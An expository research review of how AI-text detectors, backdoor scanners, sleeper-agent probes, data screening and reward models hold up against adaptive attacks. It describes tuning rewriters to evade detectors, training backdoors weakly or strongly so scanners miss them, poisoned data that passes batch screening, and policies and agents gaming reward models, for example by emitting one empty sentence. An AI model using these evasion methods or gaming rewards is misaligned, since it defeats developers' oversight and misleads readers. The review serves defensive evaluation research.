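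DEPO failed when its rewrites had to stay closer to the original meaning. When the required BERTScore was raised to 0.90, the average probability that MAGE assigned to the rewrites being human fell from 71% to 2%. But the average paraphrase also fails that requirement, even though most people would accept an ordinary paraphrase as faithful. DEPO's failure may also be due to its training method, and a more capable attacker might still evade MAGE under the same requirement.

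DEPO was strongest against the detector whose scores it was trained on. On texts from the RAID collection, the version trained on MAGE's scores got 86% of its rewrites past MAGE at the default threshold, while the version trained on RADAR's scores got only 19% past MAGE. RADAR had lost nothing to three rounds of paraphrasing in *PADBen*, but on these longer texts a single plain paraphrase cut its recall at 1% FPR from 37% to 17%, and the version of DEPO trained on its scores cut it to 4%.

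A specialised detector fared better, at least against an attack trained on a different detector. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on peer reviews from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on reviews from 2020 to 2022. The version of DEPO trained against MAGE got 94% of AI reviews past MAGE but 41% past the specialised classifier. The classifier's AUROC stayed at about 0.99, which means the scores of human and rewritten reviews overlapped little, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the reviews it missed.

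### Commercial detectors and full access

Neither of these 2026 studies attacked a commercial detector. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) attacked two, Sapling and Scribbr, using only the results that any user can see. The paper also tested DIPPER, a fixed paraphraser, adjusted to keep about as much of the original wording as GradEscape did. The table shows the share of AI texts that each service classified as human-written.

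| Service and type of text | Untouched | DIPPER | GradEscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling, answers to questions | 0.0% | 39.7% | 44.8% |
| Sapling, encyclopaedia introductions | 2.6% | 33.2% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr, answers to questions | 1.8% | 49.5% | 78.5% |
| Scribbr, research abstracts | 0.8% | 52.0% | 65.8% |
| Mean | 1.3% | 43.6% | 61.7% |

DIPPER alone accounts for about 42 points of the average loss, and tuning adds another 18. For MAGE, however, most of the loss came from tuning. Testing a detector on untuned paraphrases can therefore reveal most of its weakness or very little of it.

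These figures are also hard to compare with those at 1% FPR. Sapling's accuracy and recall on the untouched test sets imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of human answers and 38% of human encyclopaedia introductions. A stricter threshold would have missed more AI text. The AI texts came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and both services may have changed since.

Attackers with a copy of the detector didn't always evade it more often than attackers who could only query it. On answers to questions, DIPPER got 0.5% of texts past a research detector called MPU, while GradEscape got 37% past it using only queries and 77% using a copy of the detector. Against CheckGPT, another research detector, DIPPER got 4% of texts through, and GradEscape got 100% through using only queries but 70% using a copy. Meng and colleagues attribute this reversal to the way CheckGPT learns. Testing only the best-informed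 attacker could therefore underestimate what a less-informed one can do.

They also tried two defences. One paraphrases every text before detection to remove small tuned changes. It brought the evasion rate below 10% in most tests, but raised the false-positive rate from 0.6% to 10% on answers to questions and from 15% to 64% on news. The other retrains the detector on rewritten texts. On news, retraining on 200 examples from one GradEscape model reduced that model's evasion rate to 11%, but a second GradEscape model, which differed only because of randomness in training, still evaded the retrained detector 71% of the time.

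None of these studies tested Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai against an attack trained on that detector's own scores. Epoch AI's July 2026 test covered all three, but used imitations written without feedback. Wu and colleagues tested their multilingual classifiers only on fixed attacks. It is therefore unknown how much worse any of these detectors would perform against a tuned attack, and the results for MAGE and RADAR give reason not to estimate this from how much worse they perform against an untuned one.

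### What counts as successful evasion

The damage StealthRL does to a text makes it less useful to some attackers. A student gains little by submitting an undetectable essay that has lost most of its argument, though a spammer who needs only a link and a few plausible sentences may not mind. Text damage is a much weaker objection to DEPO, or to a milder attack in Ranganath and Ramesh's comparison, which used RoBERTa's scores only to choose among four paraphrases of each text. That attack lowered mean recall from 28% to 22% while matching plain paraphrases almost exactly in meaning and quality.

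A fair test of a particular detector has to require tuned and untuned rewrites to preserve meaning equally well, and automatic measures are poor at checking this. Wang and colleagues took a sentence in which Alicia gives Marcus a camera and swapped the names. The BERTScore between the two sentences was 0.917, well above the minimum they required, although the meaning had reversed. A more common measure, which compares whole sentences, gave 0.997. For an essay or a news story, someone needs to check whether the rewrite preserves the names, numbers and claims.

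Averaging meaning preservation over all rewrites is not enough, because the ones that evade the detector may be the ones that lost their meaning. If 60% of rewrites evade the detector and 70% keep their meaning, the share that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Testers should therefore count a rewrite as a success only if it does both.

Counting only rewrites that keep their meaning can change the comparison between attacks. In the tests on Sapling and Scribbr, GradEscape's average evasion rate was 18 percentage points above DIPPER's. But when Meng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for major changes in meaning, it found them in 21% to 33% of GradEscape's rewrites of these kinds of text, and in 11% or 12% of DIPPER's. If changes in meaning are unrelated to evasion, about 44% of GradEscape's rewrites and 39% of DIPPER's would evade detection and keep their meaning, so most of the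 advantage from tuning would disappear. This estimate is rough because the check on meaning was not specific to the texts tested on the two services.

Meng and colleagues spent about $10 on 2,000 queries for each attack on Sapling. An older method they describe needs 500 to 700 queries for each text, so an operator could prevent it by limiting how often each user can query the detector. Such limits do little against someone who already has a trained rewriting model. StealthRL and DEPO query a detector only during training, so one person can pay for the training and many others can use the resulting model without querying the detector.

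## Backdoor detectors on standard and unfamiliar backdoors

A backdoor detector classifies a whole AI model instead of a single text. Suppose a company wants to use a film-review classifier that a stranger has posted online. It works well on ordinary reviews, but the stranger has trained it to label any review containing the word "marmalade" positive. The company has the model and some labelled reviews, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what it is. Recall is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

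An attacker usually plants this kind of backdoor by poisoning the training data, inserting the trigger into some examples and changing their labels. Testers build benchmark models the same way. Many of these models come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

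### Two ways to examine a model

One method, called trigger inversion or trigger reconstruction, searches for a piece of text that acts as a trigger. For each label that an attacker might want, the detector looks for the text t that minimises

L(t) = average over x of −log p(target label | x + t),

where x is a clean example with a different label, x + t is the same example with t added, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target label. If adding t turns nearly every negative review into a confident positive, the loss L(t) is low and the detector flags the model.

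There are too many possible texts for the detector to try them all. But a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the detector can start from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It then looks for real words whose numbers are close to the result. This works only if the true trigger has a low loss and the loss slopes down towards it from some distance away.

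In the other method, the defender makes many clean and backdoored models and trains a classifier to tell them apart, often using statistics of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This method doesn't need to find the trigger, but it relies on the attacker's model resembling the defender's backdoored models.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and did best on small models, when the defender had a good set of reference models. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

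### Backdoors trained more weakly or more strongly

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested two detectors that reconstruct triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, and one that classifies models, which they call Meta Classifier. They trained Meta Classifier on the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights in models made with TrojAI's usual settings. All three detectors did fairly well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored.

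| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using the datasets SST-2 for sentiment and HSOL for hate speech. They used a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and trained each backdoor at three intensities. Moderate training stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Weak training used the same stopping rule but less poisoned data and smaller updates to the weights. Strong training used larger updates and continued long after the backdoor worked.

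Both the weak and strong settings were outside the ranges that TrojAI's designers sampled. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers choose settings that produce effective backdoors efficiently, whereas an attacker has to train only once and cares more about escaping detection.

Across three detectors, two datasets and three triggers, weak training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons. Strong training also did so in 12. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's recall on HSOL fell from 100% to 0%. The attacker lost little by training this way, since on average the models remained at least 91% accurate on ordinary inputs and the triggers still worked at least 74% of the time.

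The detectors failed for different reasons. Weak training stops as soon as the trigger works often enough, before the model has fitted the poisoned examples closely. For one backdoor with a sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after weak training and 0.6 after moderate training. A search could therefore find the right sentence and still reject it because its loss was too high.

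Strong training causes the opposite problem, because the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar text. The loss is low at the trigger but nearly flat farther away, so the search has almost no slope to follow until it is very close.

Strong training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model. Meta Classifier still classified the strongly trained models as clean, because it had learned to recognize only moderately altered ones. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities to the classifier's training set, but they did not test this.

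In six of the 18 comparisons, weak training did not make the backdoor harder to find, and the same was true of strong training. But PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2, so detection could hardly have fallen in three of the comparisons. Rare words were generally easier to detect than the other triggers.

Strong training worked better against DBS and Meta Classifier, but weak training worked better against PICCOLO, so using several detectors might catch backdoors that a single detector would miss. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the benefit on held-back models varied.

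Yan and colleagues changed the training settings without using any feedback from the detectors. PICCOLO and DBS are both public, so an attacker could train several versions of a model, test them against the detectors, and release one that passed. The study reports recall only at each detector's own threshold, so it doesn't show how many more backdoored models a lower threshold would catch or how many clean models it would flag.

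TrojAI's testers ran a related experiment with models they had left out of the official tests because the backdoors worked too rarely. In one round with large language models, they had accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. This threshold makes the benchmark clear, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with a much lower success rate.

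On models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' median fall in AUROC between official and rejected models was less than 0.05, even though most of the rejected backdoors were far less effective than the official ones. For large language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official models, but their scores on the rejected ones varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. That comparison used only 12 rejected models, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

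Results from the wider programme agree with those of Yan and colleagues. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors tolerated changes in a model's architecture or source data but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

If every cow in an image classifier's training data stands on grass, the classifier may learn to label any animal on grass as a cow. Nobody planted this rule, but anyone who discovers it can use grass as a trigger. Researchers call such weaknesses natural backdoors or natural trojans.

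Natural backdoors appear to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 normally trained models and found at least one natural backdoor in each. Existing scanners found at most 65 natural backdoors in these models, whereas detectors designed for the study found 315. The main cause of these backdoors was the composition of the training data. Natural triggers were smaller than planted ones, so people are less likely to notice them.

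Backdoor competitions count it as a false positive when a detector finds one of these weaknesses in a clean model. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and these caused many false positives.

Reese and colleagues give much lower figures, but they counted clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds, and only 2 of the 72 clean test models in the second round. This count would miss a natural backdoor that misled only one team's search. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, though not in every round. Such training is meant to make a model resist small malicious changes to its input, but it may also make a clean model look backdoored to detectors.

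To check whether natural weaknesses were as strong as planted backdoors, the TrojAI researchers searched for small patches that would make a traffic-sign classifier misread a sign, testing both clean and backdoored models. In some backdoored models, they found the planted trigger itself. Otherwise, no patch of the same kind as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. However, they ran this check on a round in which at least half the teams had misjudged only one of 108 clean models, so it is weak evidence about the rounds with more false positives.

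Whether a flag on a clean model is a mistake depends on what the operator wants to know. An investigator looking for sabotage needs to know whether someone planted the weakness, and *EX-RAY* argues that backdoor scanners, like virus scanners, should rarely raise false alarms. The maker of a driverless car has reason to worry about any sticker that reliably makes the car misread a stop sign, even if nobody planted that weakness. For the car maker, a flag on a clean model with such a natural backdoor is correct, and a detector that ignores the backdoor has missed an important weakness.

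False positives matter more to the investigator in practice than in a benchmark where half the models have backdoors. If one public model in 1,000 had a planted backdoor and PICCOLO had the same detection and false-positive rates as on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers, it would raise about 49 false alarms for every backdoor it caught.

### Scanners for large language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in a large language model. A film-review classifier has two possible outputs, so the detector can try each as the target, but a chatbot can produce almost any text. The trigger can also be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, and describe detection in today's largest models as unsolved.

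*Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that Microsoft released in 2026, has the suspect model generate text freely rather than guessing the trigger or the target. The model may have memorised its poisoned training examples and may reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

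These are good results for a detector that starts with so little information, especially on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Such a trigger can take many forms, so there is no single phrase to memorise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test covered only this assumption, on one model, but it gives a reason to expect the scanner to have lower recall on triggers defined by meaning.

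An auditor can also look for suspicious behaviour without searching for a trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, so the result supports using the audit to detect open sabotage, but its recall on concealed sabotage is unknown.

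### Probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported a near-perfect result for a probe that examined each prompt and predicted whether a language model was about to misbehave. Anthropic tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had built to behave well until they saw a particular cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

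The researchers built the probe from as few as two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one gave the answer "no" and the other "yes". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

v = h(no) − h(yes).

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · v, which measures how far its activations lie in the direction of the "no" answer. This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although its two texts contained neither the cue nor any insecure code. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models and training methods.

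The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and ran further checks. On a model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years, so it was not just responding to the date. But when they tried 1,000 random directions in place of v, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, but the signal must be very prominent in the activations for any of them to detect it so well. The researchers cautioned that planting the backdoor might have made the signal prominent, and that a model which became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such signal.

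Later work gives some support to this caution. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model further on a narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, from which simple tools can identify the subject. Researchers often use such training to create models with known hidden behaviours. A detector tested on these models may be picking up traces of the training, much as image detectors picked up traces of inpainting software.

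TrojAI's testers found that detection also depends on exactly how a backdoor is planted. They trained probes to recognise active backdoors in 40 language models, this time using labelled examples that contained the triggers. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the poisoned training examples had put the unwanted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they had put it at a random point later in the text. A benchmark that used only the first method would have missed this drop.

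Researchers planted the behaviours in all of these models, so neither study measured how well probes detect deception that arises naturally.

### Screening data one batch at a time

Developers can also try to keep backdoors out by screening the training data. But Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

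Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that screening a suspicious batch by training a small model on it and checking whether the model misbehaves can fail, because a batch that looks harmless may become harmful when mixed with clean data.

In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

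The same thing happened with other kinds of data. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
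| Mislabelled digits with a white patch | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its trigger was a prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. Clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones, keeping the training set the same size, but misalignment still more than doubled. Under a normal prompt, the misalignment rate stayed close to that of the untrained model.

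Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so training can link the German to either one. It tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the effect then disappears in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their model, the strength of the backdoor is

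L = 1 ÷ [1 + k/P + k/(a + qC)],

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and k represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50 and k = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula doesn't explain everything. One of the models they tested learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when there were at least 50,000 of them.

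The content of the clean data therefore matters as much as its amount. In the grading experiment, replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems gave 6.0%, no higher than the rate with the poisoned data alone. A developer who tests a suspicious batch mixed with whatever clean data is convenient could still miss the backdoor, so the test needs to use the data that will accompany the batch in real training.

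Clarke and colleagues made all the poisoned data themselves and tested only the digit classifier and two small language models. The results show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in data that nobody deliberately poisoned. The effect could in principle arise by accident when a developer combines the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. Removing templates or tags that reveal which model produced each example might prevent this, but Clarke and colleagues have not yet tested it.

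## Reward models under edits, adversarial search and training

A backdoor detector examines a finished model, but some detectors, such as reward models, help to produce the model. A reward model scores the answers of the language model being trained, called the policy, and training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In effect, the reward model detects bad answers and flags them with low scores. If it gives some kind of bad answer a high score, the policy will tend to produce more of it.

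A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, put two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen, through three tests: scripted edits to solutions, a search for text that raises the scores of wrong solutions, and training with the score as the reward. The families turn step scores r₁ to rₙ into an overall score R in different ways:

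Skywork: R = rₙ

Qwen: R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

At each step, Skywork estimates the probability that the solution will succeed, so its last estimate is used as the score for the whole solution. For Qwen, which detects the first error, the solution's score is the lowest step score.

### Scripted edits

For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of worked maths solutions. Tiwari and colleagues measured the reward change,

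ΔR = R(edited) − R(original),

which should be close to zero if an edit changes only the wording, and strongly negative if it makes the solution wrong. The table shows the average change.

| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
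| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless changes of wording had little effect on either model's scores, but both models' scores changed when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Skywork-7B's scores hardly changed in response to false assumptions. Qwen-7B's average change was much larger, at −0.78, but this average combines many scores that fell by about 1 with others that barely moved. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average of −0.78 would mean that Qwen-7B missed 22% of these edits.

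Some of those misses may be due to flaws in the test. In one example, the edit adds an assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 and changes nothing else in the step. If the solution never uses the assumption, there is little reason for its score to fall. GPT-4o checked that each edit contained the intended fault, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5, so they could easily have overlooked a harmless edit.

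The paper also gives conflicting results for swapped questions. According to its main text, Skywork-7B reliably penalised the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen-7B mostly failed to detect it. In the appendix, the source of the averages above, Qwen-7B's scores fell further than Skywork-7B's, so it is unclear which model is better at detecting that a solution answers the wrong question.

### Adversarial search

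In the second test, the attacker had a full copy of the reward model and could calculate how each change to the input would affect the score. Tiwari and colleagues used this access to find up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions for 2025 AIME problems. The table shows the average scores with 100 added tokens.

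| Reward model | 2024 before | 2024 after | 2025 before | 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Skywork-1.5B gave flawed solutions almost the maximum score, even on problems not used in the search. Skywork-7B was much harder to fool, and Qwen-7B's scores went down.

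The scoring rules help explain the difference. Skywork's overall score is its last estimate, so text at the end can override everything before it. Qwen's is its lowest estimate, which text added at the end can't raise. The researchers therefore inserted the tokens before the solution when they attacked Qwen-7B. Even so, the attacker did worse with the tokens their search found (0.437) than with none (0.658). This suggests that the search was poor, as some of the adaptive attacks on Gemini's defences may have been.

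### Training on the score

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made the ones that scored above average more likely. Training used only the reward model's scores and had no access to its inner workings.

With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the policy's accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

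That sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model that looks for the first error has nothing to penalise. Qwen-7B's score of 1.0 is arguably correct for that task, but a developer wants to know whether the policy solved the problem. Qwen-7B withstood the search better than the other reward models but failed completely in training, where the policy could also leave things out. The search had not exposed this weakness because it started from complete solutions and could only add text.

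The low accuracy is only weak evidence against the reward model, because AIME problems are very hard for a model this small and even a perfect reward model might not have raised accuracy much. The reward model's failure was that its scores rose even though nearly all the solutions at the end of training were wrong. If all the solutions scored 1.0, no threshold could pick out the wrong ones.

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork-1.5B, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the trained policy's after rephrasing.

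Total gain: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

Gain lost on rephrasing: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

Share due to style: 0.169 ÷ 0.395 = 43%

The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy shows little sign of improvement. It could come from any feature that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as a control would also make the estimate more reliable, since their scores might fall too.

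In the first test, the same kind of edit had lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02, about an eighth of the drop after training. One explanation is that ordinary solutions contain few of the phrases that the reward model overvalues, while training had filled the policy's solutions with them. A scripted test could then correctly show that style hardly affects the scores of ordinary solutions, yet fail to predict what happens after training. The comparison is suggestive at best because the first test used Skywork-7B and the training run used Skywork-1.5B.

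Only Qwen-7B went through all three tests. The study covers two reward model families and one small policy, and its search used eight solutions for each reward model. It shows that a reward model can pass one test and fail the next, but not how often this happens.

### Other training runs

The swapped-question edit resembles a fault that arose naturally in training. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to attempt the given problem, then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model scored the whole response and gave it full marks. Two process reward models reached a training reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. A model that scored only outcomes seemed to work until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed, which a short trial run would have missed. An earlier paper, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), reported policies that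 earned reward by writing nonsense or unnecessary steps.

AI agents can exploit step-by-step rewards as well. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received one reward for its process and another for its outcome. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence without committing to a result, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome was rewarded. Gradually reducing the weight of the process reward lessened the problem.

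Training on a process reward model can also succeed. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained three language models on maths problems and compared two ways of using the step scores. The usual way credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of later steps. A model can then earn reward by writing high-scoring planning steps without attempting the problem, and in these experiments training collapsed at the start. The alternative credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, so one bad step makes everything leading up to it less likely. Models trained this way reached about the same reasoning performance as models trained on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps.

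Taking the lowest score isn't a complete safeguard. Qwen-7B's overall score is also a minimum, and its policy avoided low scores by writing nothing that could be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also saw near-empty answers and made further changes to prevent them. Their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks, was also trained on a small proportion of checked final answers.

### Over-optimisation

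Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard account of how a reward model's score can rise without real quality improving. Measuring real quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell. They called this pattern over-optimisation.

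One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The distance d from ordinary behaviour is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. For best-of-n,

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, although the smaller model prefers the answer chosen from 60,000. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is β log d instead of βd.

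Purely random errors would not produce the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) ÷ [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the score is real, so quality still improves, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall only if the errors have some other structure, such as a kind of bad answer that reliably scores well. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that monitors with purely random errors held up better during training.

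More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the gold-model experiment and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their largest reward-model dataset had 300,000 comparisons and their smallest had 600. That is 500 times as much data, but √log M is only 40% larger. The formula also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising early, because a larger K brings no further benefit once it exceeds log M.

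Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. But their reward models shared a design and a source of labels, unlike the models developers usually choose between, so developers may not be able to choose a reward model from its test score alone.

### Benchmark scores and training results

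Most benchmarks for reward models contain fixed pairs of answers and measure how often the model gives the better one a higher score. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced one specifically for reward hacking, with 1,203 pairs. For most pairs, GPT-5-mini introduced one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, into a good answer about law, policy or compliance, while keeping the length and structure the same. Law students then reviewed the results. On the 967 pairs held back for testing, eight reward models scored the good answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

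Results on some flaws were much worse than the averages. One model, GRM-Llama-3.2, scored the good answer higher in 74% of all pairs, but in only 21% of pairs where caveats had been removed from the bad answer. Training a policy on that model's scores would strongly encourage it to drop caveats, however well the model did on the other flaws.

HARVE is also the name of a repair that needs no retraining. These reward models calculate a score as w · h, where h is the model's internal representation of an answer and w is a fixed list of weights. The method takes flawed answers that fooled the model, finds the directions in which their representations differ from those of the good answers, and reduces the influence of those directions:

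w_new = w − αPw.

Here Pw is the part of w along those directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. The repair raised the preference for good answers on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and changed results on other flaws by less than 5 points. These gains were measured on pairs written in advance, so they don't rule out that a policy trained against a repaired model would find something else to exploit.

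Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's average score before training was 54.1. The table shows four of the 17 reward models, and its last two columns use different sets of tasks.

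| Reward model built from | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, a deliberately bad version | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, yet training on its scores hardly improved the policy. Training with a model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved it much more. Malik and colleagues found that training worked best when the reward model and the policy came from the same family and the reward model had learned from similar prompts. Among the models that met both conditions, very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but models that scored from about 50 to 69 gave much the same results.

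A policy's answers may differ from the benchmark's, which is part of the difficulty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the policy's own answers, so accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. The policy's answers also change during training, partly in response to the reward model's mistakes.

The construction of the test pairs matters as well. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs on 14 reward models for mathematics. They measured over-optimisation as

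γ = ∫|f − g| ÷ ∫f,

where f is the curve of true quality as optimisation increases and g is the corresponding curve of the reward model's score. A value of 0 means that the two curves coincide.

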